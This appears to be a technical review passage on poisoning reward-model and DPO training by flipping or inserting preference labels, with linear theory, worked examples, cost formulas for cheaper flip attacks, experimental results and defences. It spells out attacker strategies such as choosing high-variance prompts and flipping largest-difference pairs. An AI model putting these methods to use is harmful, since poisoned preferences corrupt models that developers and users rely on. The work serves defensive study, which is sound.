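Raters normally compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and usually only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Arena, where 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. If each answer appears in one pair, a reward-model data set of $N$ answers has $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$.

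Suppose that every answer had its own free score, as every model on a leaderboard does. The comparison graph would then consist of thousands of separate cliques (sets of points that are all linked to one another), one per prompt. The Laplacian $L$ would split into one block per prompt, and so would its pseudo-inverse, which determines how a flip moves HodgeRank scores. A flip would therefore change only the scores for its own prompt. The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce likelihoods would also split into one factor per prompt, with the same result.

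If only one rater ordered the answers to a prompt, a model fitted to that prompt alone would reproduce the rater's order, whether honest or not. The Bradley–Terry scores would also be infinite, because the top answer won every comparison.

Free scores would be of little use to a developer because they give no score for a new answer. They also have no common zero across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The labels therefore contain no information about whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than a good answer to another. A reward model puts all answers on one scale only because the same network weights produce every score. Those shared weights are also the only way a false label for one prompt can affect the scores for another.

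Some data sets don't fit this picture. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing answers to different prompts, which would join the cliques. Katkuri and colleagues draw their images from one shared pool, so an image can appear in several rankings and link them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole comparisons by how strongly the rater seems to prefer the winner, using signals such as response time. One such ranking can contain comparisons from many prompts, so even with free scores, a faked response time could change the size of a score gap under a different prompt.

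### Feature differences replace the Laplacian

The simplest reward model with shared weights is linear. It describes each answer by a list of $d$ numbers, called features and written $\phi(x,y)$, and computes $r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Sun and colleagues trace this kind of Bradley–Terry model to a 1973 paper by Springall. In a language model, the features can be the outputs of the second-to-last layer, so only the final layer has to be fitted.

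For comparison $c$, let $z_c$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. Least squares, the method behind HodgeRank, looks for weights that bring every $w^\top z_c$ close to 1. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$Gw=\sum_c z_c,\qquad G=\sum_c z_cz_c^\top .$$

A flip changes $z_c$ to $-z_c$. This leaves $G$ alone and changes the right-hand side by $-2z_c$, so the weights change by $-2G^{-1}z_c$. (If $G$ has no inverse, the pseudo-inverse takes its place.) For any two answers whose features differ by $u$, the score gap moves by

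$$2\,\big|u^\top G^{-1}z_c\big| .$$

If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for the rest, then $z_c=e_a-e_b$ and $G$ is the graph Laplacian. The gap between the two compared items moves by $2z_c^\top G^{-1}z_c$, which in this case is twice their effective resistance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out the same special case for their matrix $\Sigma$, which is $G$ divided by the number of comparisons.

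Bradley–Terry again multiplies each term of $G$ by $p(1-p)$, and the result holds only for small changes. The earlier result about win totals also has a counterpart. At the best fit without a penalty, the winning answers' features sum to the total the model predicts, so an attacker who flips several comparisons without changing the sum of the winners' features doesn't change the fitted weights.

The quantity $h_c=z_c^\top G^{-1}z_c$ lies between 0 and 1, and its sum over all comparisons is the number of independent directions in which the features vary, which is at most $d$. This is Foster's theorem with $d$ in place of $n-1$. For each language model, Gaebler and colleagues had about 800 rankings of two to nine answers, which imply about 10,600 pairs. In a least-squares fit to those pairs, a free score for each answer would give an average $h_c$ of 0.30. With 89 shared weights, the average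 is at most 0.008. When weights are shared, a typical flip therefore has far less effect at its own prompt, but it can also affect every other prompt whose answers differ in the same features.

A comparison has $h_c=1$ if it is the only one that varies in some direction, like a bridge in a graph. Flipping it reverses the fitted preference in that direction, no matter how much data the developer has about other directions.

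### Two prompts and one shared feature

Suppose the only feature is length, in hundreds of words. Prompt 1 has answers of length 1, 5 and 9, and one rater ranks them. Prompt 2 has answers of length 1, 2 and 3, and three raters rank them. An honest rater always prefers the shorter answer.

| | Sum of $z_c$, all honest | Sum of $z_c$, prompt 1 reversed | Sum of $z_c^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, one label | −16 | +16 | 96 |
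| Prompt 2, three labels | −12 | −12 | 18 |
| Total | −28 | +4 | 114 |

With honest labels, the weight on length is −28/114, or about −0.25, and the reward model orders the answers to both prompts correctly. If the rater for prompt 1 reverses their label, the weight becomes 4/114, or about 0.04. The model then scores longer answers higher for every prompt, which reverses the order for prompt 2 even though all three of its raters were honest and unanimous. If each answer had its own free score, the order for prompt 2 would not have changed. Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce fits to the altered labels also give length a positive weight.

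One false label outweighs three honest ones here because the answers to prompt 1 differ so much in length. An attacker who can choose which prompts to label should pick those whose answers vary widely in the feature they want to change.

Honest data protect against a false label if they vary in the same feature. If nine more honest raters each ordered a list with lengths 1, 5 and 9, the false label would move the weight only from −0.18 to −0.14. Honest labels on lists of equally long answers would not help, however many there were. If the answers to prompt 1 differed only in length and those to prompt 2 only in accuracy, the false label would have no effect on prompt 2.

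On graphs, flipping a comparison never changes another gap by more than it changes the gap between the two items compared. The example also breaks this rule. Flipping one rater's comparison of the answers of length 1 and 2 under prompt 2 changes the gap between those answers by 0.018, but it changes the gap between the shortest and longest answers to prompt 1 by 0.14, eight times as much.

### Pairs, full orderings and poorly covered features

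Zhu and colleagues study how well such a model recovers the true weights $w^*$ from honest labels. For pairwise comparisons, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat w-w^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat w-w^*)}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is a constant, $B$ limits the size of the weights and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The factor $\gamma$ accounts for lopsided comparisons and shrinks as the permitted scores grow. The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of answers, which explains why a reward model can learn from answers that raters compare only once.

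The left-hand side measures error through $\Sigma$, so it can be small while the weights are badly wrong in a direction the data hardly cover. This matters because developers train the language model to find high-scoring answers, and some of those may lie in such directions. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many honest comparisons there are.

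Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as coverage gets worse. When raters are honest but noisy, the loss then falls towards zero as data accumulate. The penalty would probably help less against poisoning, because it depends on which answers raters compared, not on whether they answered honestly. An attacker who inserts many comparisons that vary in a rare feature also improves that feature's coverage, which shrinks the penalty.

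Zhu and colleagues also suggest that new comparisons use the two answers whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. On a graph, this is the pair with the highest effective resistance. Dishonest judgments of such a pair are as harmful as dishonest judgments on a bridge.

For k-way labels, both the Plackett–Luce fit and the fit to implied pairs converge to the true weights, and $\Sigma$ averages over all the pairs in each list. Plackett–Luce has the smaller error with enough data. In simulations with three features and lists of four or nine answers, its advantage was larger for the longer lists. These results assume honest labels, so they don't show that Plackett–Luce is safer against poisoning. Each answer's pull, derived earlier for free scores, now multiplies that answer's features. A rater who ranks a strong answer low therefore also lowers the scores of similar answers to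 other prompts.

### Which earlier results carry over

| Earlier result | Does it carry over? | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison graph determines a flip's leverage | Exactly for least squares, with $G$ in place of $L$ | Scores are linear in fixed features |
| An attacker can choose the scores first and solve for the data | With changes | The attacker can find answers with the feature differences they need |
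| The true scores are recoverable if most pairs across every cut are honest | With changes, but not for typical data | Each pair has many votes |
| A filter can remove colluding raters | Not as published | Several raters judge the same pairs |
| The smallest set of flips is easy to compute for balanced data | Not in general | Each flip moves one win between two items |
| Splitting raters into groups makes a ranking impartial | Not with one shared model | A report about other people's items can't affect your own |

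The formulas with $G$ are exact only if the features stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues assume this but note that OpenAI let the features of InstructGPT's reward model change during training. In a full neural network, the slope of the score with respect to each weight takes the place of a feature, and these slopes change during training. The formulas then describe only small changes around a finished network. They can't predict the effect of poison that was present from the start and shaped what the network learned to represent. The list-reading system of Lee and colleagues is even further from the fixed-feature assumption, because an answer's score can depend on the other answers in the list. Someone who adds an answer to that list might change the other scores without poisoning any training data.

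**Inversion attacks.** On a leaderboard, an attacker can always produce a rearrangement of the fitted scores by swapping the items' names in every record. That guarantee disappears here, because an answer keeps its features whatever anyone calls it. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the rest of the strategy. Their attacker chooses target weights $\omega$ and then adds identical comparisons whose feature difference points along $\omega$. When each comparison is between two single answers, a sufficient number is

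$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\omega\rVert}{0.278}\right\rceil,$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty on large weights. With $\lambda=1$ and weights of length 1, four comparisons are enough if there are no clean data. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the formula gives about 72,000. That is an upper limit, and an attacker whose target is close to the honest weights may need far fewer.

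The attack assumes that the attacker can find two answers with any chosen feature difference. This is easy for length but much harder for thousands of features inside a network, where the required combination may not correspond to any readable text. An attacker who can only flip existing labels has even less freedom and may be unable to reach the target.

The argument behind the cut condition also limits how much contamination a linear reward model can tolerate. Two sets of weights that differ by $u$ make different predictions only for comparisons whose features vary in the direction $u$. If an attacker controls half of those comparisons, the data can support both sets equally well. Recovering the true weights therefore requires a majority of the comparisons that vary in each direction to be honest, just as a leaderboard requires an honest majority across every cut.

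But the original result assumes unlimited votes per pair. Reward-model data usually have one vote per pair, so there is no vote share to check. The filter of Datar and colleagues fails for a similar reason, since it compares raters who judged the same items. Estimating each rater's reliability is still possible if raters label many prompts. InstructGPT's team had about 40 contractors. If they had split the 33,000 prompts equally, each would have labelled about 800, and one dishonest contractor would have controlled 2.5 per cent of the labels.

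A different kind of bound, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), suits these data better. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers $K$ flips among $N$ comparisons and a learner who discards at most $K$ comparisons. The remaining flips shift the average slope of the loss by at most $K/(N-K)$ times a limit on the size of the feature differences that the learner keeps. Discarding comparisons with unusually large differences lowers this limit but also loses the honest information in them. In the length example, that would mean dropping the pairs from prompt 1. The bound limits the change in the slope, but the weights can still change a lot in a direction that few data cover.

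*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that under DPO with linear features, flipping a preference label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, whatever the current weights are, and derives a similar identity for linear reward models. To reach a target exactly, the attacker has to choose flips whose vectors add up to a given total, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-hard in general. The flow algorithm for leaderboards avoids this difficulty because each of its flips moves one win from one item to another, whereas the vectors here depend on feature differences, which can be arbitrary.

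Even with a single feature, hitting an exact weight means finding length differences that add up to a given number, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. Giving the weight the wrong sign is much easier, and an attacker can do it by flipping the pairs with the largest differences first. In the two-prompt example, this means flipping the three pairs under prompt 1. As with voting rules, an attacker can settle for an approximate result, and Yang and colleagues give two practical algorithms for finding one.

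Finding the worst label for a single list is also easy. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* proves that the ordering with the highest Plackett–Luce loss runs from the lowest current score to the highest, so sorting nine answers replaces a search through 362,880 orders. This is the worst label for the current scores, but the calculation, like the 2021 dynamic attack on rankings, leaves out how the scores respond to the false label.

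**Impartiality.** Contractors who rank a language model's answers usually have no answer of their own in the list, so the problem that impartial rules solve doesn't arise. Something closer to it arises when AI systems do the ranking. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the model being fine-tuned also graded and ranked the candidate answers, many of which it had written. It's unclear whether such a model has a stake in the result, but training can pass any bias in its rankings back to it.

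The usual remedy is to split the raters into groups and let each group rank only the others' answers. This doesn't work with a shared reward model. Suppose two companies rank each other's answers, and company A writes long ones. A can't rank its own answers, but it can favour the longest of B's. This raises the model's weight on length, and therefore the scores of A's answers. To restore impartiality, the organiser would have to score A's answers with a reward model fitted without A's labels, and B's with one fitted without B's. The two sets of scores would then come from different models and might not be on the same scale.

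## What experiments on reward models show

The formulas for linear reward models predict that a false label does the most damage when its two answers differ in the feature the attacker cares about, and that shared weights spread the damage to other prompts. Real reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so these predictions need testing. Most experiments so far flip pairwise labels.

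### Promoting or demoting one answer

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the closest neural equivalent of an attack that puts a chosen item first in a ranking. Their attacker can flip a limited number of labels but can't change the outcomes themselves. The goal is to make a Bradley–Terry reward model score a target outcome above as many others as possible (promotion) or below as many as possible (demotion).

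They compared two ways of choosing the flips. The gradient method treats labels as continuous and calculates how the trained weights $\theta$ respond to a small change $\delta$ in the labels:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{d\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L}{d\delta}.$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $H$ its curvature matrix. Other researchers used the same kind of influence estimate to find decisive votes on Arena. For a large network $H$ is too big to invert, so the attacker compresses the inputs to a few dimensions. The attacker doesn't know the network's random starting weights, so they average the result over several random starts.

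The other, much simpler method flips the comparisons whose outcomes most resemble the target, measuring resemblance by the distance between inputs, between the network's internal representations, or between reward scores.

The tests covered the safety of language-model answers, simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product recommendations, and the attacker flipped at most 10 per cent of the labels. In the safety task, a model with seven billion parameters learned from 30,000 labelled examples. Flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels, or about 90, gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. However, this task was run only once, compared with five times for the others, and used only the similarity method.

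In the robot simulations, the gradient method did better as the attacker's budget grew, and it worked about as well when the attacker didn't know the network's design. In the Atari games, where the inputs are images, the best attacks reached a success rate of nearly 50 per cent with 5 per cent of labels flipped. In these games, the gradient and similarity methods were about equally good at promotion, and the similarity method was usually better at demotion. One version of the gradient method took about 12 hours for a single attack.

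This pattern fits the linear theory fairly well. Flipping a comparison moves the target's score when the feature difference between the two outcomes points in a direction that matters for the target, which is often true when the comparison involves outcomes similar to the target. The gradient method also accounts for how much honest data covers each direction. This should make it more effective, but only if the attacker can estimate $H$ well, which is easier for a robot with a few state variables than for images.

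Demotion was also somewhat easier than promotion in the robot simulations. The labels were pairwise, so the advantage that burying an item has under Plackett–Luce can't explain this.

The 0.3 per cent figure is far below what the formula of Nika and colleagues gives, which is about 72,000 added comparisons to overcome 10,000 honest ones. That number is enough to set every weight to a chosen value, while the attacker here only needs one answer to score highly. If few honest comparisons vary in the features that set the target apart, the target is exposed in the same way as an item joined to the rest of a comparison graph by a bridge. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this, so it is only a possible explanation.

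A theorem also guarantees that an attack planned against a sample of outcomes will work on new ones if the sample is large enough. For a reward model with 20 dimensions, an error of at most 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 1.3 million outcomes, so the experiments are better evidence.

### The same effect with fewer flips

Changing a model's behaviour on every prompt should require an attacker to corrupt more labels than changing it on only some prompts. *RLHFPoison* (2023) presented RankPoison, an attack that flips labels to make a language model write longer answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) showed how to carry out such an attack with fewer flipped labels.

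Their method uses the fact that flips affect a linear reward model only through the sum of their feature differences. Take the earlier prompt with answers of length 1, 5 and 9. Flipping the comparison of 1 with 5 and the comparison of 5 with 9 changes the sum by the same amount as flipping the comparison of 1 with 9, so one flip can replace two. In general, let $a_c$ be 1 if the original attack flips comparison $c$ and 0 otherwise. With one honest label per comparison, the cheaper attack $f$ solves

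$$\min_f\ \sum_c f_c\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_c f_cz_c=\sum_c a_cz_c,\qquad 0\le f_c\le1.$$

This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it. The attacker then rounds each $f_c$ to 0 or 1, which may weaken the effect slightly.

The number of flips can be reduced further when comparisons greatly outnumber features, because more combinations of flips then have the same sum. Kusaka and colleagues tested this on two public preference data sets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, starting from a RankPoison attack that flipped 5 per cent of the labels. They trained whole language models with DPO, so the features could change during training.

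| Data and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
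| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. The method saved nothing on a third data set, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

It is less clear whether the attack with fewer flips is more efficient. With Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it used 30 per cent fewer flips than the original attack but had half the effect. A fairer test would also run the original attack with 30 per cent fewer flips. The attack with fewer flips still changes about 5,600 of 160,800 labels, or 3.5 per cent, which is far more than the share that promoted a single answer.

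Yang and colleagues tested their two search algorithms on a data set of human preferences from Stanford. They flipped seven of 50 comparisons, chosen at random, and used the result as the attacker's target. Both algorithms found the same seven flips, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in about a ten-thousandth of a second. This shows that the search can work, but the target was certain to be reachable because flipping comparisons had produced it, and seven flips are 14 per cent of the data. The test doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a target of their own choosing.

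To succeed, an attack on a reward model also has to change the language model trained on it. Wu and colleagues found a large effect on language models in the safety task. But in the RankPoison experiments, a reward model with higher accuracy on safety comparisons didn't always produce a safer language model, so damage to the reward model is an imperfect predictor of damage to the language model.

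### Defences

Poisoned preferences are hard to spot because honest people also disagree. Wu and colleagues argue that a fall of more than 10 per cent in test accuracy needn't make the data look suspicious. They tried several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning, and none worked consistently. In the safety task, the attack remained almost fully effective.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied attackers who insert new preference pairs instead of flipping existing ones, and found that detection was also ineffective against them. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model helped. The usual procedure also trains the language model on the preferred answers, so one poisoned pair can affect both models.

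The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* discards comparisons with large feature differences, and a milder version gives them less weight. Flipping a label doesn't change the size of the difference, so an attacker can't use flips to avoid either version. The paper splits the error in the gradient of the loss into a part caused by the defence and a part caused by the flips that survive it. Discarding too many comparisons can cause a bigger error than the attack would have.

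### Corrupted rankings of four answers

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* comes closest to testing false k-way labels. It uses UltraFeedback, a data set with four scored answers per prompt, and corrupts a chosen share of the training rankings in one of two ways. Near-tie errors swap the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores, while top-rank errors move a lower-ranked answer into first place.

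The experiment compares pairwise DPO, which learns from a chosen and a rejected answer, with Plackett–Luce training on the whole list. It also tests a robust version of Plackett–Luce that minimises

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded order})+\rho\,\ell(\text{worst order}),$$

where $\ell$ is the Plackett–Luce loss and the worst order runs from the lowest current score to the highest. Like DPO, all the methods train the language model directly, and they take an answer's score from how much more likely training has made it. The table gives Kendall's tau on clean test rankings for two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with $\rho=0.05$.

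| Corrupted training rankings | Pairwise, 0.6B | Listwise, 0.6B | Robust, 0.6B | Pairwise, 8B | Listwise, 8B | Robust, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
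| Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust version beat ordinary listwise training in every corrupted setting, including six with Qwen2.5 models, though most of the gains were small, and it was slightly worse on clean data. But with $\rho=0.10$, it did worse than ordinary training in seven of the eight corrupted Qwen3 settings. Small differences mean little here, since corrupting 40 per cent of the rankings with near-tie errors raised the pairwise result for one Qwen2.5 model from 0.333 to 0.365.

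Listwise training was much more robust than pairwise training when every ranking had a top-rank error. But the two methods use different amounts of data, so the difference can't be attributed to the losses alone. The pairwise method relies on the choice of best answer, which a top-rank error always corrupts, while the order of the other three answers stays intact. A fairer comparison would use a pairwise method trained on all six comparisons in each ranking.

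The paper attributes the greater damage from top-rank errors to the importance of the first choice in the Plackett–Luce likelihood. This seems doubtful, since when scores are equal, swaps at the bottom of a list change the pulls more than swaps at the top. A simpler explanation is that a top-rank error reverses up to three comparisons, some between answers of very different quality, while a near-tie error reverses one, between answers of almost equal quality.

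The robust loss also gives limited protection against deliberately false labels. When many raters compare the same two answers and each answer has its own free score, ordinary training reverses the order once more than half of the labels are false. The robust loss with $\rho=0.05$ makes the two scores equal when between 47.4 and 52.6 per cent of the labels are false, and reverses the order only above that range. An attacker therefore needs slightly more false labels to reverse the order than under ordinary training, but fewer to produce a tie.

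### Random errors and chosen ones

None of these corrupted rankings serves an attacker's goal. The errors follow a pattern, but they fall on prompts regardless of the answers' content. Tau averages over all prompts, so an attack on answers about one product or one medical question would barely change it. The small drop in tau for the 8B model under listwise training, from 0.362 to 0.321 with 40 per cent top-rank errors, is therefore only weak evidence that reward learning is hard to poison.

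Random errors also partly cancel, as they do on a leaderboard, while chosen flips add up. A certificate from Yang and colleagues shows how much this matters. Let $s$ be the change in the slope of the loss that the attacker needs, $B$ the largest change from one flip, and $\mu$ the largest similarity between the directions of any two flips, from 0 to 1. No attack with $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

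$$s^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

For a target that needs ten times the effect of the strongest flip, the certificate rules out attacks with fewer than 100 flips if $\mu=0$, fewer than 21 if $\mu=0.2$, and fewer than 10 if $\mu=1$. These are lower limits, so an attack with that many flips may still fail. A reward model's tolerance of 40 per cent random errors therefore doesn't show that it can withstand a much smaller number of errors chosen by an attacker.

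### Ranking theory applied to reward models

*CURATRON* repairs the table of vote shares before training. It first converts the shares to log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, each entry is then the difference between two scores, so the table has rank 2 and a few entries determine the rest. Isolated false entries stand out because they are inconsistent with the other entries.

Its guarantee for complete data allows fewer than $n/(512\mu^2r)$ false entries per answer, where $n$ is the number of answers, $r$ is the rank and $\mu$, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the information is spread. With $r=2$, this limit is at most $n/1{,}024$. To cover even one false entry per answer, the guarantee therefore requires more than 1,024 answers, all compared with one another, which is far more than a list of four to nine answers provides.

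Debmalya Mandal and co-authors (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, present a method that doesn't need repeated votes on the same pair. They assume an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons, either by flipping labels or by altering the features of what raters saw. The method finds a set of plausible reward models and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case reward across them. They prove that the result is close to optimal when the corrupted share is small, with stronger guarantees when the data cover the relevant features well. The role of coverage matches the linear theory, in which poorly covered features are the easiest to attack.

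Some disagreement in preference data comes from raters' different values rather than from poisoning. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2024) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda score across the whole population, assuming plenty of data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear. Suppose 55 raters prefer A to B to C, and 45 prefer B to C to A. The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

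Without C, A would come first, so an attacker who can choose which answers raters compare could change the order without any dishonest labels, as with the copied models on Arena. One proposed remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range reveals disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the minority is lying.

Thomas Kleine Buening and co-authors (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who lie to steer the model towards their own preferences. They show that one such rater can do unlimited damage under existing methods. They also find a counterpart to the impossibility theorems for voting, which is that any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, produce a policy $k$ times worse than the best possible one, where $k$ is the number of raters.

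One compromise is to fit a separate reward model for each rater and combine them using the median. If five raters' weights on length are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, the average is −0.14 and the median is −0.2. If the last rater exaggerates and reports +2, the average rises to +0.24 but the median stays the same. Under assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, the method is approximately strategyproof, and the policy it learns approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and labels increase. However, it needs enough labels from each rater to fit a model. The roughly 800 prompts per contractor in the InstructGPT example would not be enough to estimate thousands of weights for each contractor.

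### The missing test: full rankings against flips at equal cost

No published experiment appears to poison k-way labels towards a chosen goal and compare the result with pairwise flips for the same attacker effort. It isn't obvious which would be more effective, because a false ranking changes several comparisons at once, but each honest ranking also contributes several.

The theory gives a prediction for the simplest case, in which four equally good answers have free scores and 1,000 submissions are spread evenly over them. One rater lies to promote a target answer, either by flipping a comparison that the target lost or by moving the target from last place to first.

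| What every rater submits | Target's average gain over its three rivals from one lie |
|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 0.0080 |
| A ranking of four, split into pairs | 0.0040 |
| A ranking of four, fitted with Plackett–Luce | 0.0038 |

Per submission, a false single comparison is about twice as effective as a false ranking. Measured per comparison, the advantage disappears. A set of 1,000 rankings contains 6,000 comparisons, and flipping three of 6,000 separate comparisons, one against each rival, has the same effect as one false ranking split into pairs. The danger is greatest in mixed data. If nearly all the honest raters submit single comparisons and the attacker submits a single false ranking that the developer splits into six comparisons, the target gains about 0.024.

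An experiment could test whether this holds when answers share features inside a neural network. UltraFeedback would be suitable because it already has four answers per prompt. The researchers would train reward models on single comparisons, on rankings split into pairs, and on rankings fitted with Plackett–Luce. An attacker would then try to raise the scores of answers that recommend a particular product. In a separate test, the attacker would try to lower those scores, since Plackett–Luce should make it easier to push a strong answer down the ranking.

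The researchers would have to match budgets separately by false submissions, reversed comparisons and the time raters spend. In each case, the attacker should choose which labels to change by their estimated influence, and the researchers should compare the result with that of the same number of random changes. They would need several training runs per setting, and they should measure the target's scores on new prompts separately from overall accuracy. They should also train a language model with each poisoned reward model, because the RankPoison results suggest that changes in a reward model's accuracy don't reliably carry over to the language model.
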